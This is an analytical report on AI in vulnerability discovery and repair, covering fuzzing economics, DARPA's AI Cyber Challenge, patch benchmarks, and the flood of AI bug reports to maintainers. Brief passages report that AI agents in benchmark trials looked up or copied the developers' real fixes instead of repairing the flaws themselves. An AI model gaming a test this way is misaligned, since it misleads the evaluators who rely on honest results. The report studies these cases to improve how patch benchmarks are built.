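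Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. Among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities the rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. Their first version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automated fuzzing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates. They then checked the records by hand.

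Putting these rates into Rescorla's inequality shows how much depends on them:

| Estimated chance of rediscovery | Disclosure pays only if secret attacks do more damage than public ones by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart, one year) | 16.5 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 6.9 |
| 40% (Ablon and Bogart, 14 years) | 1.5 |

Neither study measured p, the chance that an attacker finds what a defender has found, so the top row is not firm evidence that bug hunting is a poor use of defenders' time. Ablon and Bogart measured how often privately held flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out this mismatch and notes that the sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. Herr and colleagues mostly measured overlap among people who report flaws to the maker. Such reports tend to stop once the maker has fixed the flaw, which probably lowers the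 count. Exploit sellers' experience also differs. Brown of Exodus, for example, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year than to 6.9.

Rescorla's model also leaves out two common cases that favor defenders. It assumes that the finder is the first person to discover the flaw, but if an attacker already knows about it, disclosure starts to end the secret attacks immediately. The model also assumes that the software is already in use. When a fuzzer catches a flaw before release, there are no machines to patch and C_public is zero, so fixing it is worthwhile however small p is. This is a major reason to run fuzzers continuously on new code.

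### Do the flaws run out?

Bug hunting could also help by leaving attackers fewer flaws to find. Repairing 40 flaws makes attackers work harder if a program has 50, but hardly matters if it has 50,000. Rescorla looked for evidence that flaws were running out by grouping vulnerabilities in a public database by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000. The rate of discovery fell clearly only for those introduced in 1999. Even using all the data in the way most favorable to depletion, he estimated that half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

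In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. They traced each flaw through the code's history to find when it first appeared. Of 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the oldest version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In their fitted model, the rate fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42. They estimated from the model that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40.

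That is good evidence of slow depletion. Half of the old flaws that people reported had lasted at least 2.6 years, in a project whose developers cared about finding them. The researchers had no measure of effort, so some of the decline could reflect people losing interest in the old code. Later findings are mixed. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and found that both programs became more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. *Software Security Economics* found no evidence that the rate of fixes was falling in the three systems it examined. It seems likely that old code improves slowly if people keep working on it, while new code brings new flaws.

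### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give the best reason to think that fuzzing favors whoever does it first and most. They analyzed more than four years of processor time spent running AFL and a similar fuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each additional flaw might require doubling the machines again.

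The reason is that flaws differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. If input number n triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one input in a thousand triggers a program's easiest flaw, one in ten thousand the next, one in a hundred thousand the next, and so on. A million inputs will almost certainly find the first three flaws and have a 63% chance of finding the fourth. Ten million inputs will find only about one more flaw than a million. Each further flaw takes ten times as many inputs as the one before.

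Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. A defender who uses a lot of computing power and fixes every flaw found can therefore make the next one too hard for most attackers to find. If the defender finds flaws but doesn't fix them, an attacker can find the same ones with little computing power.

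The researchers simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the clock on recorded runs, assuming that machines can share work without any loss. More importantly, the law holds only when both sides use the same fuzzer. A different fuzzer finds different flaws easily, so new discoveries again take little machine time at first. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* gives a small example from OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet uses. The team found a minor flaw about 25 years old when it repaired a broken harness, the small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw because the fuzzer wasn't properly testing that code.

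### What differs with AI

Fuzzers mostly find faults that make a program crash, while an AI model can read code and notice a missing permission check that never causes a crash. Google's years of fuzzing give little protection against attackers looking for flaws of that kind. Whichever side first applies the new models at scale will find the flaws that are easy to find, and the history of fuzzing doesn't guarantee that defenders will be first.

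AI also probably raises p, because many attackers and defenders now use the same few models. As an early hint of this, a Hacker News comment quotes OpenAI as saying that its security tool independently found patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used network program. That is far above the 2017 rates, but it is only one program, and a company is more likely to publicize its successes. If the overlap really is that high, each flaw that defenders find and fix is much more likely to be one that an attacker would have used, and leaving a known flaw unfixed is more dangerous.

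The bigger difference from earlier tools is that models can now do some of the work of building exploits, as Mythos Preview did in ExploitBench. A fuzzer only produces a crash, and turning that into an attack took skilled people. The median time to build a working exploit was 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data. Help with exploits benefits attackers more than defenders, who can often repair a flaw from the crash alone. It also raises C_public, because attackers who can turn a published patch into an exploit sooner will find more machines that haven't installed the patch.

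Fuzzers never wrote patches, but in July 2026 Google began attaching AI-written ones to OSS-Fuzz reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). The fuzzer supplies a crash that is almost never a false alarm. Google's AI agent, CodeMender, then looks for the cause, writes a fix and tests it. For now, a Google engineer reviews each patch before it goes to the maintainer. AI also helps fuzzers reach more code. SC Media reports that AI-written harnesses extended OSS-Fuzz's coverage by more than 370,000 lines in 272 projects and led to 26 bugs that Google says it couldn't have found otherwise. That is a small number compared with the 50,000 bugs OSS-Fuzz has found in total.

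The advantage that OSS-Fuzz gave defenders also depended on Google paying for the computing. Kilian and Ingram say that scanning large programs continuously with the strongest models is too expensive for most open-source projects, and that scanners relying on AI alone often produce many false positives. Google has an interest in promoting its own combination of tools, but Coverity's experience supports the concern about false positives, since its customers ignored reports they didn't trust. An attacker can scan a program once, discard the false positives and exploit the real bugs, while the maintainers have to pay for another scan each time the code changes.

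## How well can AI repair vulnerabilities?

For most flaws, AI agents can now write a patch that stops a known attack, often for a few dollars. But when researchers checked the patches more strictly, about a quarter to about 70% held up, depending on how hard the flaws were and how thorough the checks were. So Google is probably wise to have an engineer check CodeMender's patches.

### A contest that paid most for patches

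The biggest test of AI repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organizers planted flaws in programs such as curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models couldn't repeat fixes from their training data.

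The fullest account is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a group that includes both contestants and organizers. A system could submit four things:

- A proof, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6 points.
- A verdict on whether an automated warning was genuine earned up to 1 point.
- A bundle, which linked the submissions about the same flaw, earned up to 7 points, but any wrong link turned the reward into a penalty.

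The organizers based these values on what helps a maintainer. A patch fixes the vulnerability, while a proof only shows that it exists. A correct bundle saves the maintainer some investigation, but an incorrect one wastes their time.

They also rewarded speed. Each proof, patch or verdict was worth its full value multiplied by:

0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × time allowed)

Teams had 12 hours to examine a whole program and 6 hours to examine a recent change. A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour task earned 0.875 × 6 = 5.25 points because nine hours remained.

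Finally, the organizers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The organizers kept the penalty light for small error rates so that teams would try new techniques, and made it steeper for teams that submitted many wrong guesses. Real maintainers are much less forgiving. Coverity's customers began to ignore its tool at an error rate of 30%, which would have lowered a contestant's score by less than 1%.

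To earn points, a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organizers had found for that flaw, and the program still had to pass its functional tests. In the semifinal a year earlier, a team could patch only flaws it had proved itself, which hurt systems good at repair but poor at discovery. The final dropped that requirement, and three teams tried patching flaws without a proof.

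### What the finalists achieved

Carney's award-day slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later revised the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%, according to an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The note gives no reason for the change. Zhang and colleagues leave out five projects that the contest didn't score, which may account for the seven missing flaws. DARPA's text also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

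These percentages combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as patched if any of them patched it. No single system came close to patching 43 flaws.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. On the day of the awards, DARPA announced 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later used the complete contest database and counted 25 flaws and 12 patches, so their count is probably better. Many of the 25 flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space, which usually lets an attacker stop the program but not take it over.

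DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task. Carney defines this as the cost of any success, including a proof or a correct verdict on a warning, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, which implies roughly 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions after removing duplicates, so those successes probably include many repeats. Dividing each team's spending by its number of accurate patches gives a better estimate of the cost of a repair: about $3,300 for Team Atlanta, the winner, and $1,600 for Theori, which finished third. Both figures include the cost of finding the flaws.

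| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Share accurate | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

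The organizers counted redundant patches as inaccurate, so the accuracy column doesn't show how often each system misunderstood a flaw. The two teams with the most patches also submitted bursts of bad ones on one or two challenges, probably because they didn't filter out duplicates. Shellphish's 100% is based on 11 patches, each of which it tested by fuzzing the repaired program for five minutes before submitting it.

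The ranking depended more on which systems kept running than on which were best at repair. The contest had seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied only basic techniques, but applied them reliably, would have finished in the top three. Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place without its 16.3-point accuracy penalty, and the difference in prize money was $1.5 million.

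Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer in parallel on many processors, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Its task was easier than the contestants' because they aimed it at the right part of each program and counted the best of three runs. The organizers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find, to test repair. The AI systems found 54 flaws in total, but the 22 that the fuzzer missed are better evidence of what language models added.

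### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave all 63 flaws, each with an input that triggered it, to two simpler AI agents, Claude Code and a small agent specialized in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, and the specialized agent's passed for 57. Two reviewers then read these patches and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the specialized agent's 57 (46%) were wrong. The language models cost about $341 in total, but the review took two person-weeks.

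In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta repeated the experiment with ten combinations of newer models and coding tools. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, down from 38%. The true improvement may be larger, because the older agent had three separate runs at each flaw and the newer ones had one.

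The researchers found 145 wrong patches that had passed the automatic checks, and sorted them by type. Some patches belong to more than one.

| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed what the program does | 55 | Adds a needed check, but also exits early and skips later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarges an area of memory instead of correcting the miscalculated size |
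| Added too weak a check | 28 | Limits memory requests, but still allows huge ones |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 | Trusts the length that a network packet gives for itself, which the attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong defense | 15 | Restricts a dangerous lookup feature that should have been switched off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect repair |

All 145 came from just 34 of the flaws, so different agents tended to fail on the same ones. Defenders could ask for expert review when several agents propose conflicting patches, but the shared failures also make agreement between agents less reassuring. Team Atlanta had one agent choose among patches by several others, and that agent usually did as well as the best of them or slightly better.

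The symptom of a flaw can appear in different code from its cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby should pack them into a list before passing them on. Because of one wrong number in its compiler, mruby sometimes failed to do this when there were exactly 15. The code that received the arguments then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

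mruby's developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which made sure that the value really was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere in the program still caused the same fault. And if the first argument happened to be a list, the program passed the check and carried on with the wrong arguments, without any warning.

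### Harder flaws and newer models

Shen and colleagues built *PatchBench* around flaws like this, where the code that causes the crash is not where the program crashes. They moved 213 old flaws in C and C++ programs into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines so that a remembered fix would no longer work. On an older benchmark, they had found that about 25% of AI patches closely matched the developers' published patches.

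They tested 11 agents and gave each the crashing input. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but properly repaired the flaw in only 45.3%. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the crashes and repaired 59.2% of the flaws. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 a task added only 2.3 percentage points, which fits Kassianik and colleagues' finding that extra spending did little for investigators. The systems from the contest's top three teams, upgraded with newer models, all did worse than the best general-purpose coding agents. Zhang and colleagues' view that engineering mattered more than technique may therefore be dated, since a general coding tool now does much of what the teams had to build.

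The most pessimistic results come from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws, in Chrome, Linux, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI, Exim and Gemini CLI. Developers had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, spread across nine prompts and three ways of working. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, the researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to succeed.

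They excluded attempts in which an agent had tried to look up the real patch, which left 6,080 of the 6,480. noze's *Model-generated patches*, a summary on a company blog, gives the results:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaves.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behavior.
- 53.9% failed to fix it or introduced a new flaw.

More than a third of the successful patches blocked the known attack and left its cause in place.

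These percentages come from a hard test, so they don't show how often AI patches fail in general. The researchers chose flaws whose real fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. They also varied how complete and correct the information in the prompts was, so the average includes attempts based on poor information. Six flaws are also a small sample, no matter how many times the models try to fix each one.

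The grading has also drawn criticism. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded their own and each other's patches. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, the paper admits that the graders missed most of the defects. That makes the exact figures much less reliable. But missed defects make patches look better than they are, so the criticism doesn't show that the patches were better than reported unless the graders also rejected many good ones.

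### What a sound patch test needs

Much of the variation in these results comes from the grading, judging by Le, Shi and Xing (2026), *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects and graded each patch in four stages. The program had to build, survive ten runs of the crashing input, pass the project's existing tests, and pass the tests its developers added with the real fix. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time.

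One of the bugs, in the programming language PHP, shows why the last stage matters. PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when given a decimal number and an empty list. The developers corrected how it recognized input types. Another plausible patch makes the function reject the input with an error just before the point where it crashed. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the second also rejects a decimal number paired with the text "0", which PHP should accept, and only the developers' new test catches this.

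Each kind of check misses something that a later one might catch:

| Check | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The known attack no longer works | Patches that do nothing | A guard against that one input |
| Other attacks on the same flaw fail too | Guards that are too narrow | A patch that removes the faulty feature |
| The project's existing tests pass | Damage to the main features | Changes that no existing test covers |
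| The developers' new tests pass, or outputs match those of a correctly repaired copy | Changed behavior near the flaw | Mistakes on inputs that nobody tried |
| An expert reads the patch | Misunderstood causes | Whatever the expert overlooks |

Shen and colleagues applied most of these checks in *PatchBench*. The top three agents' pass rates fell from more than 97% to 75–82% when patches were tested against many attack inputs instead of one, and to 57–59% once the program's behavior was also checked. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left the cause partly unrepaired.

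Graders can also be too strict, because a flaw may have several good fixes. In a test of five models on 20 known flaws, giovannigatti (2026) found that five of the security tests rejected valid patches, and correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. Le and colleagues' method could have the same problem, since a developers' test may accept only one design when another would also be safe. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to avoid this in *CWE-bench* by having people review every task and by testing how the program behaves, regardless of how it was repaired.

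Testers also have to control what the agent can see. In Le and colleagues' trials, an agent with web access fetched the real fix within its first four actions, and another copied an earlier related fix from the project's history. Telling agents how to build and test a C or C++ program raised the share of crashes they stopped by about 20 percentage points. Maintainers know how to build their own software, but they have no published fix to consult for a newly discovered flaw. To make the test realistic, testers should withhold the fix, supply what a maintainer would normally know, and report both choices with the score.

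### Human patches fail too

Human developers also write bad patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites research that found about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw completely and 5% introducing a new one. When Shen and colleagues checked the developers' fixes for *PatchBench*, they found the same problem and discarded tasks where the official patch hadn't removed the cause of the flaw.

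This is a fair objection to the benchmarks, because most of them can't measure how often humans fail. Le and colleagues accepted a bug only if the developers' patch passed all four of the benchmark's stages, so human developers automatically score 100%. None of these studies gave human engineers the same flaws, information and time limit as the AI.

But the 12% figure for human patches is not directly comparable with the 20% to 46% of AI patches that passed automatic checks and were still wrong. The human patches had presumably been reviewed and released, whereas the AI patches were first drafts that no person had read. Review would remove some of the AI errors, and human first drafts are surely worse than what developers publish, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

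A wrong patch does more harm if people trust it. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. That goes too far when criminals are already exploiting the flaw, because even a narrow guard may stop the current attacks. The claim is more accurate when a maintainer closes the report and stops working on the flaw.

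Speed is the best argument for AI repair. The contest systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, while software makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, according to Google Project Zero figures that Shen and colleagues cite. But writing the patch was probably a small part of those 52 days. To measure how much AI helps, researchers would have to give maintainers real flaws, let a random half of them use AI, and compare how long each group took to produce a patch that passed expert review.

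## What happens to AI-found bug reports after they are sent?

A correct patch protects nobody until a maintainer has read it, accepted it and released it, and during 2026 AI models found flaws much faster than maintainers could do that. Some flaws drop out at each step in the chain from discovery to release, so the number of released fixes is a product:

released fixes = found × share confirmed × share accepted × share fixed × share released

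Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 100 possible flaws in one program in a month. Half of them are real. The maintainers accept 80% of the real ones and reject the rest because they already knew about them or don't consider them security problems. They have time to fix 25% of the flaws they accept, and 90% of the fixes make it into the next release. Users get 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 9 fixes.

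The rates in the formula depend on how busy the maintainers are, so a model that found twice as many flaws may not bring users the 18 fixes the formula predicts. If maintainers have 180 hours a month, and need one hour to check a report and eight to fix a flaw, checking 100 reports leaves them 80 hours, enough for ten fixes.

| What the maintainers receive | Hours spent checking | Hours left for fixing | Flaws fixed |
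|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reports, half of them wrong | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 200 reports, half of them wrong | 180 (20 reports unread) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 50 correct reports | 50 | 130 | 16 |
| The 50 correct reports, each with a good patch that cuts the fixing time to two hours | 50 | 130 | 40 |

Real maintainers wouldn't check every report before fixing anything, so doubling the number of reports wouldn't stop fixes completely. But a better bug-finding model can still leave a project with fewer fixes if nobody filters its reports.

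### Project Glasswing's public record

Through Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gives companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself, reports some of the results to maintainers and keeps a public ledger of them.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing since it began. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings as of November 2, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September 8, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The number of duplicates had risen from 2 to about 1,670, yet Anthropic's stated true-positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that proved real, had gone up from 91.4%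 to 94.2%. Garrity finds that increase suspicious and calls the fix count a staggering failure.

His numbers match Anthropic's, but some of them don't mean what he takes them to mean. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2 gives more detail:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it real | 6,009 |
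| Maintainers received a report after such a review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received a report without one | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 629 |

Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 findings makes the project look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures for a German AI news site and found that the ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, so it lags well behind the patches Anthropic knows about. Garrity has linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

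For many of the 7,349 entries, the public sees only a hash (a code computed from the details, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered them), a status and a severity rating. Anthropic names the program and the type of flaw only after the maintainer's deadline to fix it has passed.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked as a duplicate repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity instead reads the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Anthropic withdraws an entry if someone else already knew about the flaw, but the 419 withdrawn entries also include retractions and edits, so the ledger doesn't show how often other people find the same flaws. VulnCheck did notice some overlap in June. Some patches were older than Anthropic's reports, and a company called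 AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

The true-positive rate is more open to criticism because it covers only the 17% of findings that the firms reviewed. These aren't a random sample, since Anthropic gives the most serious findings priority. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if someone had already reported the flaw or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Duplicates don't lower the rate, which answers Garrity's suspicion, but this also means that 94.2% is not the share of findings that would help a maintainer.

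Garrity is right that fixes are slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies an early version of the figures, which show 1,596 reported flaws as of May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had patched only about 39% of them more than five months later. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must be for later reports. Anthropic may not know about every fix, though, and has since removed some duplicates from its totals.

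Cornelißen also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Companies that control their own code can skip several of the steps that delay open-source reports, so these repairs could be a large part of Glasswing's benefit, but outsiders can't count them. Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVEs, though that count also leaves out flaws that defenders repaired before attackers could exploit them.

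### Reports that are wrong

Outside firms can't review findings as fast as the models produce them. In October 2026 Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). That month the company opened OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who sign up. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings.

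By November 2, the dashboard's count of unreviewed reports had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many of the reports it had sent because they duplicated its own findings. If most of the drop came from duplicates, roughly a third of those bulk reports covered a flaw that Anthropic had already found and counted.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has published the project's results. By November 6 he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of 34 that VulnCheck tallied, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet decided on 9. It had therefore rejected 76% of the reports it had finished assessing, far more than the 30% that Coverity's customers would tolerate.

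Garrity cites curl's figures as a reason to doubt the 94.2%, but the two numbers cover different reports. He attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner, whose findings the outside firms don't check. The firms and the maintainers also use different standards. A firm can confirm a bug that a maintainer rejects because it lies outside what the project tries to protect against, so the rejected reports may include genuine bugs.

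More than 60% of the reports on Anthropic's dashboard were sent without outside review. If other maintainers rejected them as often as curl's did, about 2,450 of the 3,225 would be wrong. At one hour each, rejecting them would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Nobody has published enough data to tell whether curl is typical.

Reviewed findings can also turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Cornelißen recounts a May blog post in which Stenberg described five findings that Anthropic had presented as confirmed. After hours of checking, curl's developers concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low.

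Maintainers who can't read every report want to start with the most dangerous flaws, but their severity ratings often differ from the models'. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms, by contrast, gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88% of the 1,868 findings on Anthropic's comparison chart. Maintainers' ratings most likely differ because they know how people use their software. For example, a flaw in a feature that almost nobody turns on looks worse to someone who sees only the code.

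OpenAI's Patch the Planet program has people check the model's findings before they reach maintainers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, which can add to maintainers' backlogs. Engineers at Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, therefore reproduce every finding, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. This moves the work from unpaid volunteers to paid specialists but doesn't remove it, and Anthropic's firms had reviewed only about one finding in six.

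Cornelißen runs a much smaller version of the same approach. His team reported 120 AI-found flaws in 15 projects after checking each one, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He compiled these figures himself, and 120 reports spread over 15 projects don't overload maintainers. Still, the result suggests that many maintainers will promptly fix flaws when they receive a few well-supported reports.

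### Reports that are right but too many

Filtering out wrong reports doesn't help a maintainer who receives more correct ones than he can handle. Stenberg's project has had to limit its security work as well as complain about report quality. It declared a pause in the summer of 2026, called the "summer of bliss". Since October 26 it has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports. Public reports save the maintainers from handling each minor flaw in secret, but attackers can read them too.

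The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects such as Express, followed curl's example. Its office for issuing CVEs stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026), an insider, writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in the JavaScript world, and that the Foundation wanted them to know that taking a break is fine. The Foundation watched for emergencies during the pause, and none came. Slightly fewer reports than usual came in, and the office issued no CVEs.

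September was a record month anyway, with 34 CVEs in its first 16 days. By late October the office had published 146 in 2026, compared with 3 in all of 2025. Some of that rise may come from more projects using the office, but the worldwide total of CVEs had also more than doubled from the same date a year earlier, to 86,430. The totals include flaws that people found without AI, and Gascón warns that counts don't measure severity or quality.

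The pause did no visible harm, but three weeks without an emergency is weak evidence that pausing is safe, since an attacker can wait much longer to use a flaw. The pause is better evidence of how short of people these projects are. Unlike a bank's security team, which can hire more staff when its queue grows, volunteers can only work longer or stop.

Linux has many more developers than most open-source projects, and they are struggling as well. They used to fix about 500 CVEs in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number has risen to nearly 2,000, based on a chart from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". More reports are therefore turning into kernel fixes, but only because people are working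 much harder to fix them.

### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

OpenAI went further in November 2026 and produced a patch along with each flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run on the Linux kernel with an unreleased cybersecurity model. The agents looked for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, outlines the method, and a Russian news item, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), adds most of the numbers:

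1. Scout agents picked 5,034 pieces of code, about 7% of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents flagged 2,308 possible flaws in that code.
3. Triage agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines.
4. Exploit agents built 1,169 working exploits, which took advantage of 948 different flaws.
5. The system drafted patches for people to review.

The run cost $1.21 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. In DARPA's contest a year earlier, Theori's system had cost about $1,600 per accurate patch. The comparison favors OpenAI's run, because the contest's graders had tested Theori's patches, while kernel developers still had to review OpenAI's drafts. If a fifth of the drafts were wrong despite passing automatic checks, as in Team Atlanta's tests, about 190 of them would need more work.

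Some news reports described the flaws as already patched, but OpenAI says only that it generated the patches and that maintainers are moving quickly to apply them. That is believable for the kernel, where companies pay many of the developers and one central group can act on the reports. But 948 flaws are nearly half as many as developers now fix in a whole release, so even a fast response would take up much of their time. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many of the 948 patches reached a released kernel and how long each took.

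People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That makes the run's discoveries less impressive, but patching those flaws is especially urgent because attackers can read the same discussions.

An attacker with the same model could have stopped after the fourth step, but OpenAI still needed the kernel's developers to judge and release its patches.

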